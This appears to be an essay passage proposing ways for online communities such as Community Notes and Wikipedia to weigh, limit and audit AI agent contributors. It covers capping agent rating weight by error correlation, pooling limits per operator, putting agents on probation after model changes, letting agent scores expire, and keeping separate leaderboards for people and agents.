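Under human-only judging, agents could write and forecast, but only people could rate or vote. This would keep agents' correlated errors out of the ratings, at least until people started having agents rate for them. If a community ran short of human raters, it could admit agents but cap their combined weight on each item at 1/r human ratings, where r is the correlation between agents' errors, measured on items with known answers. At r = 0.4, the cap would be 2.5 human ratings, however many agents took part.

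Limits could apply to each operator instead of each account. An operator with six top-rated Community Notes accounts may be allowed to publish 3,000 notes a day across them, but a pooled limit would allow only 500. Failures should also be pooled, so that an operator can't retire a bad account and keep a lucky one. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament whose leaderboard ranks the people who build the bots. A pooled limit requires knowing which accounts share an operator, for example through verified phone numbers or agent identifiers.

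An agent could also go on probation whenever its model changed. Wikipedia's bot policy similarly allows small fixes to an approved bot but asks for discussion before larger changes. Suppose people check the first 50 contributions after a change and restore the agent's standing if no more than five are wrong. A new model that is right 95 percent of the time would have about a 96 percent chance of passing, while one that is right 80 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance. At three minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours.

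But the operator has to report the change, and may prefer not to. X can't see how developers build their AI writers, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Communities would therefore also need some random checks.

Letting scores expire would help when an agent changes and nobody reports it. In the earlier example of an agent whose accuracy fell from 95 to 80 percent, a score based on only the latest 200 contributions would be 87.5 percent after 100 contributions by the new model, instead of 93.6 percent. The same rule would be harsh on a volunteer who took a year off to look after a child and whose skills had hardly changed. A community could reasonably let agents' scores expire quickly and people's slowly, or not at all.

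Separate leaderboards would work best if they used the same measures, so that anyone could compare people with agents. Those measures should reward quality more than volume. HackerOne, for example, shows how often a researcher's reports are valid and how serious the reported flaws are. People who rely heavily on AI would still be hard to place. A community could let them choose a leaderboard, but ask anyone near the top of the human one to explain a few randomly chosen contributions.
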